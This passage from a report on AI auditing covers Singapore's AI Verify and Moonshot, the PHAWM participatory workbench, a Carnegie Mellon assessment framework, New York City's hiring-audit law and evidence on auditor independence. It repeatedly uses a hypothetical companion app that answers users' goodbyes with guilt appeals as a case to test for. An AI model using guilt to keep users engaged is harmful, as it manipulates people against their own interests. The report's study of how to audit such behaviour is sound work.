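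The suggested check against the EU AI Act gives 21 answers equal weight. Users set the score threshold between partial compliance and non-compliance, so an auditee that disliked its result could lower the threshold.

### AI Verify and Moonshot

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source a year later. It has a written framework and a software toolkit. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 numbered checks under 11 principles, including 17 for safety, six for fairness and one for explainability.

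Each check links a desired outcome to a process and a piece of evidence. For example, one outcome under transparency is that users and other affected people get accessible information about the system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to design a company policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A vendor of résumé rankers could pass this check with a good policy even if no applicant had ever benefited from it. An auditor would have to talk to applicants to check the outcome itself.

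The AI Verify toolkit measures a model's outputs without examining its internal computations. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the user uploads a model file and a test dataset, then picks the tests. The software runs the data through the model, compares the outputs and compiles a report, which might include a bar chart of fairness measures. The technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness, so readers of a report depend on the process checks for the other eight principles.

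According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the AI Verify toolkit could test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, but not generative models. For example, it could test a conventional program that scores résumés, but not a chatbot that reads them. The foundation extended the written framework to generative AI in May 2025.

Moonshot, a separate program from May 2024, tests applications built on language models. It runs benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and supports red-teaming. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of asking an application whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken, when it is a Malay dish. A tester who sends several hundred such questions can estimate how often the application gets facts about Singapore wrong.

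Moonshot also runs the core tests from Singapore's Starter Kit. The foundation has added bias in decision-making to the four risks in the kit's first version, which fills the most obvious gap for a résumé ranker, but the list still omits emotional dependence. The kit sensibly advises testers to report confidence intervals and examine individual failures. A triage assistant that gets 95% of its questions right is more dangerous if the other 5% are about chest pain than if they are about opening hours.

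Neither part of AI Verify determines what is ethically acceptable. According to the 2023 primer, the toolkit defines no ethical standards and gives no pass or fail. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes developers using the toolkit to demonstrate claims about their own systems. If a vendor claims that callback rates differ by less than five points, the software can confirm the claim, but it can't determine whether a five-point difference is too much. A vendor can also limit itself to modest claims that are easy to verify.

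The published material contains little evidence of how many real problems the software has found. Google, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered and others advised on the design of AI Verify, which suggests that companies find it usable. Singapore's pilot tested live applications, but it was a trial of outside testing in general and cannot show what these two programs add. The pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), lists more automation of technical tests as one remaining need. In the sandbox that followed, firms may use other tools, and the foundation wants to know why they did not choose its own. If it published those reasons, outsiders would probably learn more about the software's weaknesses than they could from promotional material.

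### The PHAWM workbench

In all the tools described so far, experts decided in advance what to look for. The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM) lets the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions choose instead. The project has £3.5 million in funding and more than 30 researchers from seven British universities. They released a free, open-source tool on 18 February 2026, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

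PHAWM is general-purpose in an unusual way, because its procedure is fixed but its criteria are not. An audit of the résumé ranker would have four stages:

1. The organisation that starts the audit describes the ranker in plain language.

2. It invites people to take part, such as recruiters and job applicants.

3. Each participant names good and bad effects, chooses ways to measure them, and decides whether the ranker meets their criteria. One applicant might fail it for giving no reasons, while a recruiter passes it for saving time.

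4. The organisation collects the results and draws up a plan of action.

*Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, 2025) presents an interactive diagram that guides people through its method. Users first choose between predictive and generative AI, then say how much of the system they can see. The diagram uses the neutral word "event" instead of "harm", and participants can rate an event's likelihood and size and say whether it is good or bad. O'Hara and colleagues say the method is at an early stage and has yet to be tested across different fields.

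In workshops on lay auditing, 17 people who were not AI experts, including patient representatives, teachers and parents, examined two AI systems. One, used by NHS Scotland, predicts which patients will need hospital treatment within a year. The other, a prototype, analyses young children's speech for signs of how attached they are to their caregivers. University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that the participants easily spotted potential problems, including some that the developers did not seem to have considered. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) adds that some of the effects the participants named are missing from existing lists of AI harms.

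This is fairly good evidence that affected people notice things that experts miss. It is weaker evidence about the workbench, because the workshops were meant to help design such tools and did not test the finished product. Naming a possible effect also does not show that it happens.

The hardest part for participants was deciding how to measure the effects they had named. They found this daunting, though step-by-step prompts and examples helped. They may also be unable to apply even a well-chosen measure themselves. For example, a job applicant can insist on equal callback rates for equal résumés, but somebody else has to prepare and run thousands of pairs. Participants also disliked having to pass or fail each aspect of a system and suggested a third option for effects that fit neither, but the version released in February still ends in a pass or a fail.

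*WeAudit* (2025) reports a longer trial of a similar tool. Over three weeks, 45 people used it to look for bias and other harms in Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into images. Ten industry practitioners then assessed the tool's design, partly based on the users' reports. Asking the people who would have to act on the reports is useful, although a practitioner who likes a report may still not fix anything.

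PHAWM's main weakness is that, in stages 2 and 4, the organisation that starts the audit picks the participants and decides what to do about their complaints. For example, a company that sells AI companions could invite only happy subscribers.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

In the framework that Kim and colleagues designed at Carnegie Mellon University, an outside assessor starts with a responsibility matrix. Its rows are six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities), and its columns are the stages of the system's life. Each cell records how involved a group was at that stage. If the cell for end users is empty at the stage when the company decided what to build, the assessor can ask about that gap.

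The assessor then interviews people from each group and collects data, code and documents. Each topic then gets two ratings in a maturity matrix, one for process and one for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, one topic is whether the system fits the organisation's work. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task now, and the outcome is lagging if the old way is better on every relevant count. The two ratings would therefore show if a careful team had built a useless product.

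The assessor combines the ratings into a grade for the whole system:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge it.

2. It falls short of the industry's baseline expectations.

3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.

4. It follows best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because it lets an assessor report a company's refusal to share information as a finding, so the company cannot simply treat the audit as unfinished.

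The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was the document tagger, which the firm had already shut down. According to interviews with four employees, leaders had pushed for the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, which was still in testing, helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people about it. One of its users wanted concrete information about the model's effects but had no way to get it.

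A test of outputs alone would have missed these problems. The tagger's failure mainly wasted money, but the housing case also involves an ethics risk, since the agency may be using a model to decide who gets help when its own staff cannot see the model's consequences.

The evidence is still thin, as Kim and colleagues largely admit. They collected no data on either system's performance, so they could not properly test the half of the matrix that rates outcomes. The main text of their paper describes problems but grades neither system. If their scale is read strictly, both systems might deserve the first grade on it. The researchers also applied the framework themselves, and they had used the interviews about the tagger to help design the matrix, so the matrix was likely to suit the tagger.

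They interviewed nobody in need of housing. A member of the agency's staff doubted that such people would understand the questions at all.

Six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit organisation also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected it to be easy to learn. But one repeatedly called it too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment. The research was partly funded through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. This does not justify dismissing the findings, but it adds to the case for an independent trial.

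Another weakness, which matters more for ethics, is that Kim and colleagues wanted their topics to apply to any use and to carry equal weight. In an assessment of the housing tool, fit with existing office routines would then count as much as any other topic, even one that might determine a family's chance of getting a home.

### What better evidence would look like

All four research teams and agencies can cite people who found their tools helpful or at least took part in designing them, whereas about two-thirds of tools offer no evidence at all. But "helpful" can mean that a tool found a fault, made a meeting go smoothly, or produced a document for the file.

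Kim and colleagues say that, ideally, researchers would assign the framework to some organisations at random, help them carry out its recommendations, and follow their systems for years to see whether the systems improved more than those of other organisations. They considered this beyond the scope of their paper.

A cheaper, narrower experiment could test whether the tool helps auditors find faults. Researchers could build a résumé ranker with ten known faults, such as a bias against career breaks and an appeals address that nobody monitors. They could give it to forty auditors, half using the tool and half working as usual, and compare the faults each group finds, its false alarms and the hours it spends. This would not show whether companies fix what auditors find, but it would separate the tool's contribution from the auditors' skill, which none of the trials above can do.

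### Ticking boxes and using judgement

Critics of these tools worry that people will use them as a substitute for thinking. For example, someone could carefully measure the accuracy of software that supposedly predicts criminality from a face without asking whether it should be built. Ojewale and colleagues cite research by Wong and colleagues on 27 AI ethics toolkits, which mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and rarely address who holds power in a company. Ojewale and colleagues also describe "audit washing", where a company uses an audit to make an unethical practice look legitimate.

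Numerical explanations can also discourage further questions. The survey's most popular tool for performance analysis, measured by activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. A neat SHAP chart might show a recruiter that years of experience did the most to lower an applicant's ranking, and the recruiter may then not ask whether the ranking was justified. Critics argue that SHAP values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was justified.

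Defenders reply that a good tool gives judgement a structure. Without one, people overlook things, and colleagues tend to overlook the same things. The drug-discovery leader thought about ownership only because somebody asked about it. The volunteers in the PHAWM workshops had many views about harm but needed prompts to turn them into something measurable. Kim and colleagues go further and treat judgement as a skill assessors must have, for instance to rephrase a question for someone without technical training.

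There is some evidence that ordinary people's judgements are consistent enough to be worth collecting. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, 110 participants evaluated 13 government systems that use algorithms to inform decisions. They adjusted their views to the details of each case while applying their own ideas of fairness consistently. But they did not always prioritise the biases they had recognised, so a tool that only collects complaints may not reveal which biases people most want a developer to fix.

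The defence works best for tools that require reasons, and much less well for those that accept a bare yes or no. An assessor who must explain why a process is "basic" has to think about it, and someone else can challenge the explanation. A practical test is whether users can record a problem that the tool's designers did not foresee. PHAWM's participants can do this because they write the criteria, but a company that only runs Moonshot's ready-made benchmarks cannot, however many questions it sends.

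Assessors who can use their own judgement can notice new kinds of wrong, but one may also be harsher than another. Three of Kim and colleagues' six experts expected errors, and inconsistent judgements by different professionals were among the possible causes.

### Fitting a general tool to one use

*How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's CDDO, presents a testing framework with 11 principles as a shared baseline for departments to adapt, because there is no single way to test AI. The companion app and its guilt appeals are the clearest example of what adapting a general tool involves.

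The Question Bank includes a question on whether a system respects people's autonomy. The app's maker would presumably answer yes and might even believe it. To get a useful answer, the assessor needs a description of the use, such as a completed NIST worksheet, and a more specific question about what the app does when a user says goodbye. The maker could still lie, but it would have to describe specific behavior.

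The assessor then needs long, friendly test conversations that end at bedtime. Moonshot's existing benchmarks contain facts, insults and attempts to extract data, so somebody has to write these conversations, run them through the finished app with its character and memory switched on, and decide which replies count as guilt appeals. "I'll miss you" is a borderline case. Two or three people should rate the replies separately, and some of these raters should be users who have tried to stop using the app.

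An assessment also needs a limit above which the app fails. If the app answers 4% of goodbyes with a guilt appeal, a general tool can report that figure, but whether it is acceptable depends on the user. An assessor might allow an occasional "so soon?" to an adult and none to a fifteen-year-old, and should set both limits before seeing the results.

An assessor who uses the Carnegie Mellon matrix has to drop its equal weights. A simple veto would cap the overall grade at 2 if the character fails the limit on guilt appeals, whatever its other ratings. Someone also has to repeat the test when the maker changes the character's instructions.

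Even with that extra work, the general tools still provide the software that sends messages and stores replies, the interview questions about who approved what, and a report format that readers know. The parts fitted to a scenario can also be reused. In April 2025 the AI Verify Foundation merged Veritas, which helps financial institutions meet the testing requirements of Singapore's financial regulator, into AI Verify, so a bank no longer has to start from the general version. Similarly, one set of bedtime conversations could be used to test every companion app on the market. The first audit would be expensive, but the tenth might cost little more than running a general benchmark, provided that someone keeps the conversations from companies that would train their apps to pass.

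## What an audit tests: New York's hiring law

An assessor of the companion app has to decide what to measure and how much is too much. For automated hiring tools, New York City law specifies what to measure but sets no limit. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may not screen candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Researchers have since collected and reanalysed the published audits, so this law provides the best evidence on what audits using a fixed criterion can and cannot detect.

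### Selection rates and impact ratios

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the résumé ranker selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. There are two common ways to compare them:

demographic parity gap = 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points

impact ratio = 20% / 30% = 0.67

New York uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors calculate it for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. This can produce 23 ratios for one tool.

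The gap between two selection rates and the ratio of one to the other can give quite different impressions. If a tool selects 90% of men and 80% of women, the gap is 10 points and the ratio is 0.89. If it selects 3% and 2%, the gap is only one point but the ratio is 0.67. The gap of 2.12 points that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo would mean a ratio of about 0.96 if the favoured names had a callback rate of 50%, and about 0.58 if their rate was 5%.

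Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice works against a group whether or not anyone intended it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb". In the example, the ranker would have to select six more women to reach 0.8.

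New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure, keep using the tool and comply fully with the law, although the figure may help someone sue under other laws. Readers therefore have to choose their own threshold, and most use 0.8.

A low ratio does not prove that the tool treats similar people differently, because the ratio also depends on who applied. If fewer of the women hold a licence that the job requires, a ranker that gives identical résumés identical scores could still end up at 0.67. A ranker that marks women down could reach 1.00 if the women who applied were better qualified. The paired résumés that Gao and colleagues used can separate these cases, though they cannot measure what happens to real applicants. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a related check on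 individual decisions, to run alongside the ratios, and would have a person review each decision that the check flags. (Other measures of fairness can conflict with the impact ratio even when the data are perfect.)

Many tools give scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1.00. But if the top 20 scores all belong to men and the employer interviews 20 people, no woman gets an interview. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed that this measure can miss bias in theoretical examples and in real recruitment data. The measure in an earlier draft of the rules, which compared average scores, could also miss bias.

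### Small groups

In a worked example in the city's rules, a résumé-screening tool selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women who apply. Their selection rate is 0.79 times that of White men, the group with the highest rate. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

In the same example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. This gap passes the four-fifths rule but probably isn't noise. On a standard significance test, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 100 if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate. The rule flags the gap between the 17 women and the White men, which is probably noise, since a gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in three.

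If a tool selected people by coin toss, a group of 17 would have a selection rate below four-fifths of the expected rate about one time in six. An audit with several small groups may well contain a low ratio by chance alone, and this becomes more likely as the number of ratios grows.

The rules deal with this by letting the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a percentage is the wrong safeguard, because a ratio is unreliable when the number of people in the group is small. The city's second worked example has 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Four is 2.4% of 168, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four score above the median. That rate ties for the highest of any group, so it is the benchmark for everyone else. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, every other group's ratio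 would have dropped by about a quarter. Yet in a dataset of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people for a reliable ratio.

The auditor must still publish the excluded group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader can work out the missing ratio. In the audits collected for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), employers left out 20% of the ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups.

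### Missing, pooled and invented data

Many applicants decline to state their sex or race. The city does not allow auditors to guess these from names or infer them with software, so the calculation excludes these applicants and the summary reports only how many there were.

Suppose another 50 people applied to the employer above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the ranker rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 200, or 15%. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 80 out of 200, or 40%. The men's rate is 30%, so the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33, and the audit can't establish which sex did better. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also publish the selection rate of the people with missing data. If the ranker selected 12 of the 50, for example, publishing that rate would show that the women did not do much better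 than the men, because the women's ratio could be no higher than 1.03 even if all 12 were women and the 38 rejected were all men.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. For the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest possible value of each ratio. When they assumed that all the missing people might belong to a single group, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

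An employer may also rely on data pooled from many users of the same tool, if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose our employer pools its data with a larger company, where the same ranker selected 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The pooled rates are 30% and 28.7%, a ratio of 0.96. The employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.67.

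The companies in a pool need not be hiring for similar jobs. A tool that ranks applicants for both office junior and surgeon jobs can therefore have a single ratio covering both, which defeats the purpose of assessing by application scenario. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. They think the audits of HireVue hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely include results from the same underlying analyses.

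If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. In one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another every group in the data had exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit seems able to reveal anything about the tool.

### Ethics risks that the ratio leaves out

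Even a complete and accurate set of ratios covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A ranker that marks candidates down for career gaps could reject people who have been ill or pregnant, and the audit would not detect this unless it also produced a difference between the sexes or races. According to Gerchick and colleagues, a study of the public comments on the rules by Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had helped to keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits.

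The audit also doesn't test validity, which is whether the tool's scores are related to the job. The city's second worked example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The rules show how to calculate the resulting ratio of 0.33, but they don't require anyone to define culture fit or check whether people who have it do better work. A tool that ignored the résumés and ranked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in any large group, so it would do well in the audit without identifying who was qualified. A state bill, A. 3779, would require employers to assess changes in validity as well as disparate impact every year, and send the results to a public registry.

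The employer also does not have to tell applicants why it rejected them, though it must tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool considers and, on request, what type of data it uses.

The law requires the notice to let a candidate "request an alternative selection process", but the rules add that employers need not provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, which overstates it. A candidate with a disability may have a right to an accommodation under other laws, but an employer can refuse anyone else who asks for a human reader.

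### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

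The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer that gives the ranker's score the same weight as a manager's opinion is not covered, but would be if it gave the score slightly more weight. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected to this definition in draft because it seemed to cover only tools that replace human judgement entirely or predominantly. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the scores.

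Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", since the absence of an audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. When the team and Consumer Reports wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. Another had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind that needed an audit.

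The study has limits. It mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent by email. Some audits may also have been too well hidden to find in half an hour, though that is partly a finding, since a real applicant would have missed them too.

The numbers stayed low beyond the first few months. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires an audit every year while a tool is in use.

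Interviews that Groves and colleagues held with auditors working under the law, reported in part by Wright and colleagues, suggest one reason why audits are scarce. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Interviewees also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, though this is less serious if one small group below 0.8 is enough to count as a violation. The auditors also had serious trouble getting the data they needed.

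Keeping an audit private can be a rational choice. Fines start at no more than $500 and rise to at most $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs.

If employers published only flattering results, low ratios would be rare. They were rare in the early sample, where nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. In the later, larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, though never for sex alone. The gap is smaller than it looks because the second figure counts audits, and an audit with 23 ratios needs only one below 0.8 to be included. Still, the later figure shows that some employers publish unflattering results. The interviews are better evidence than the ratios that some audits go unpublished, but nobody knows how many.

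### The Comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The hotline's failure to pass on complaints may partly explain why DCWP had received very few. Another reason is that applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists.

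DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how the companies had posted the results. All 32 came from lists of companies that had already published an audit, so the comparison shows how carefully DCWP checked those companies but nothing about employers that had not published one.

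DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. These two steps would have done the most to reveal employers who ignore the law. DCWP had earlier testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law.

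The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given it more money and staff, and that it now has a research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The changes at the department make enforcement more likely, but better enforcement would mostly produce more audits with the same things missing.

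Other states have not rushed to copy the audit. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe two alternatives. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race and other protected traits. It also requires employers to tell workers about the AI, but by June the state had postponed the rules on how to do so. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices and no bias audit, although courts may consider an employer's own testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An earlier version of the Connecticut bill would have made employers state the main reasons for a rejection. The final one dropped this. (The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, cover more of these risks.)

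### Narrow questions and broad ones

New York's experience could support either side of an old argument over whether audits should use a narrow criterion that anyone can check or a broad one that covers what matters.

One argument for a narrow criterion is consistency, since auditors can interpret a vague word like "fair" differently. Ojewale and colleagues found that auditors struggle to apply consistent standards, and cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. An impact ratio also takes little work to calculate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to automate the city's tests, although they too list problems with the metrics and the reliability of the data.

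Liability is another reason. In the consultation behind NTIA's guidance, ForHumanity argued that if auditors can be held liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. This makes sense for auditors, because a statement that the women's ratio was 0.67 on a given dataset can be proved right or wrong. If an auditor signed a statement that the ranker is ethical, anyone who disagreed could bring a claim, and the auditor would have no calculation to cite in defence. A sensible auditor would refuse to sign, or would add so many qualifications that the statement meant nothing.

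The argument against narrow audits is that people read too much into their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of that audit. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Liability could make this worse, because it gives auditors a reason to answer questions that are safe for them and avoid those that matter most to applicants.

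Auditors apply even this narrow criterion inconsistently. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use as the benchmark. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

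But outsiders could spot the impossible ratios only because the city had published a formula. The Comptroller's staff could show that DCWP had missed problems because the requirements were specific enough to check. If the law had merely required hiring tools to be "fair", DCWP could have looked at 32 companies and declared 31 of them fair, and nobody could have proved it wrong.

So the narrow side is right about how to word a question, and the broad side is right that one question is too few. An audit can ask several narrow questions about different wrongs. For the résumé ranker they might look like this:

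| Ethics risk | A question close to yes or no | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Do paired résumés with and without a year's sick leave get callbacks at rates within one point of each other? | Disabilities that show up in other ways |
| Validity | Do the people it scored higher get better performance reviews a year after hiring? | Whether the reviews are fair, and how the rejected applicants would have done |
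| Explanation | Did every applicant in a random sample of 100 rejections receive a specific reason? | Whether it was the real reason |
| Appeal | Did a person reread the résumé in every appeal within 30 days? | Whether that person had an open mind |

An auditor could sign the answers to all four questions with little fear of a lawsuit. The right-hand column shows what was given up to make the questions checkable, and publishing it next to the answers would make it harder for a vendor to claim that its tool is free of all bias. A narrower name would also help. Wright and colleagues use "disparate impact audit" instead of "bias audit" because the calculation covers only one kind of bias against a few groups.

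Some questions, such as whether an employer should score job applicants for culture fit at all, are matters of judgement, and splitting them into checkable parts would miss the point. An auditor could address them in a separate written opinion that gives reasons but no pass or fail. The law could then hold auditors liable for concealing or inventing evidence, while leaving them free to reach conclusions that the employer or a court thinks are wrong.

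## Who the auditor is: independence and competence

Anyone with the data can check an impact ratio by recalculating it, but readers of a written opinion on whether an employer should score people for culture fit have to decide whether to believe its author. Laws and proposals usually try to address this problem by requiring a third-party auditor. That helps only if the auditor has less to gain from a favorable finding than an insider would, and knows enough to reach a correct one.

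### Why an outsider might be more honest

The argument for third-party audits has four steps:

1. A company gains when an audit finds nothing wrong. The résumé ranker's vendor will sell more licences with a clean report than with a bad one.

2. The company's employees share that interest, through their pay and prospects.

3. People who gain from a finding are more likely to reach it, sometimes without realising.

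4. An outsider gains nothing from a good finding, and so deserves more trust.

Step 1 of the argument holds better for published findings than for private ones. A hospital wants to know whether its triage assistant misses strokes, and its own staff may find out sooner than an outsider would, but the hospital has much less interest in making that finding public. The argument therefore supports outside audits mainly where people outside the organization will rely on the result.

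Step 4 is the weakest because the vendor usually chooses and pays the outside auditor. An audit firm that fails the ranker this year may lose the contract next year, and other vendors may hear about it. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this worry, since the firm still hopes for future work. A small firm with one big client may find it harder to deliver bad news than an employee protected by labour law.

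Credit ratings show the same pattern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one of which charged the companies it rated while the other charged investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

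### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on hired auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year, and they hire and pay the auditor themselves. The rules were strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

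Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010:

1. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.

2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.

3. Engineers from independent colleges measured 20% of the readings again on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.

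4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, 93% of the auditors' readings were within the limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Most of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

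Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the terms of the work.

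The trial changed four things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Re-checks alone would be a weak incentive, for example, because an auditor who wants plants to hire it again would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The trial didn't test this reasoning, although the researchers also have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

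Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. The reform made audits more honest, but it did not lead more plants to submit them. Roughly 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, because AI vendors also tend to choose and pay their auditors. The finding that degrees, certificates and the threat of expulsion were not enough to keep auditors honest applies to AI auditing too.

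Re-checks like those in Gujarat suit the narrow, checkable questions in an AI audit much better than the matters of judgement. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get roughly the same number, and so should two auditors who run the same thousands of paired résumés through a ranker. But two honest people can disagree about whether "I'll miss you" is a guilt appeal. If auditors' pay depended on matching a second opinion on such questions, they would learn to guess what the second person was likely to say.

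AI is in one way easier to re-check than a factory, since an unannounced test of a companion app requires only a phone and an account. But the maker may have updated the app since the audit, so a different result doesn't prove that the auditor lied.

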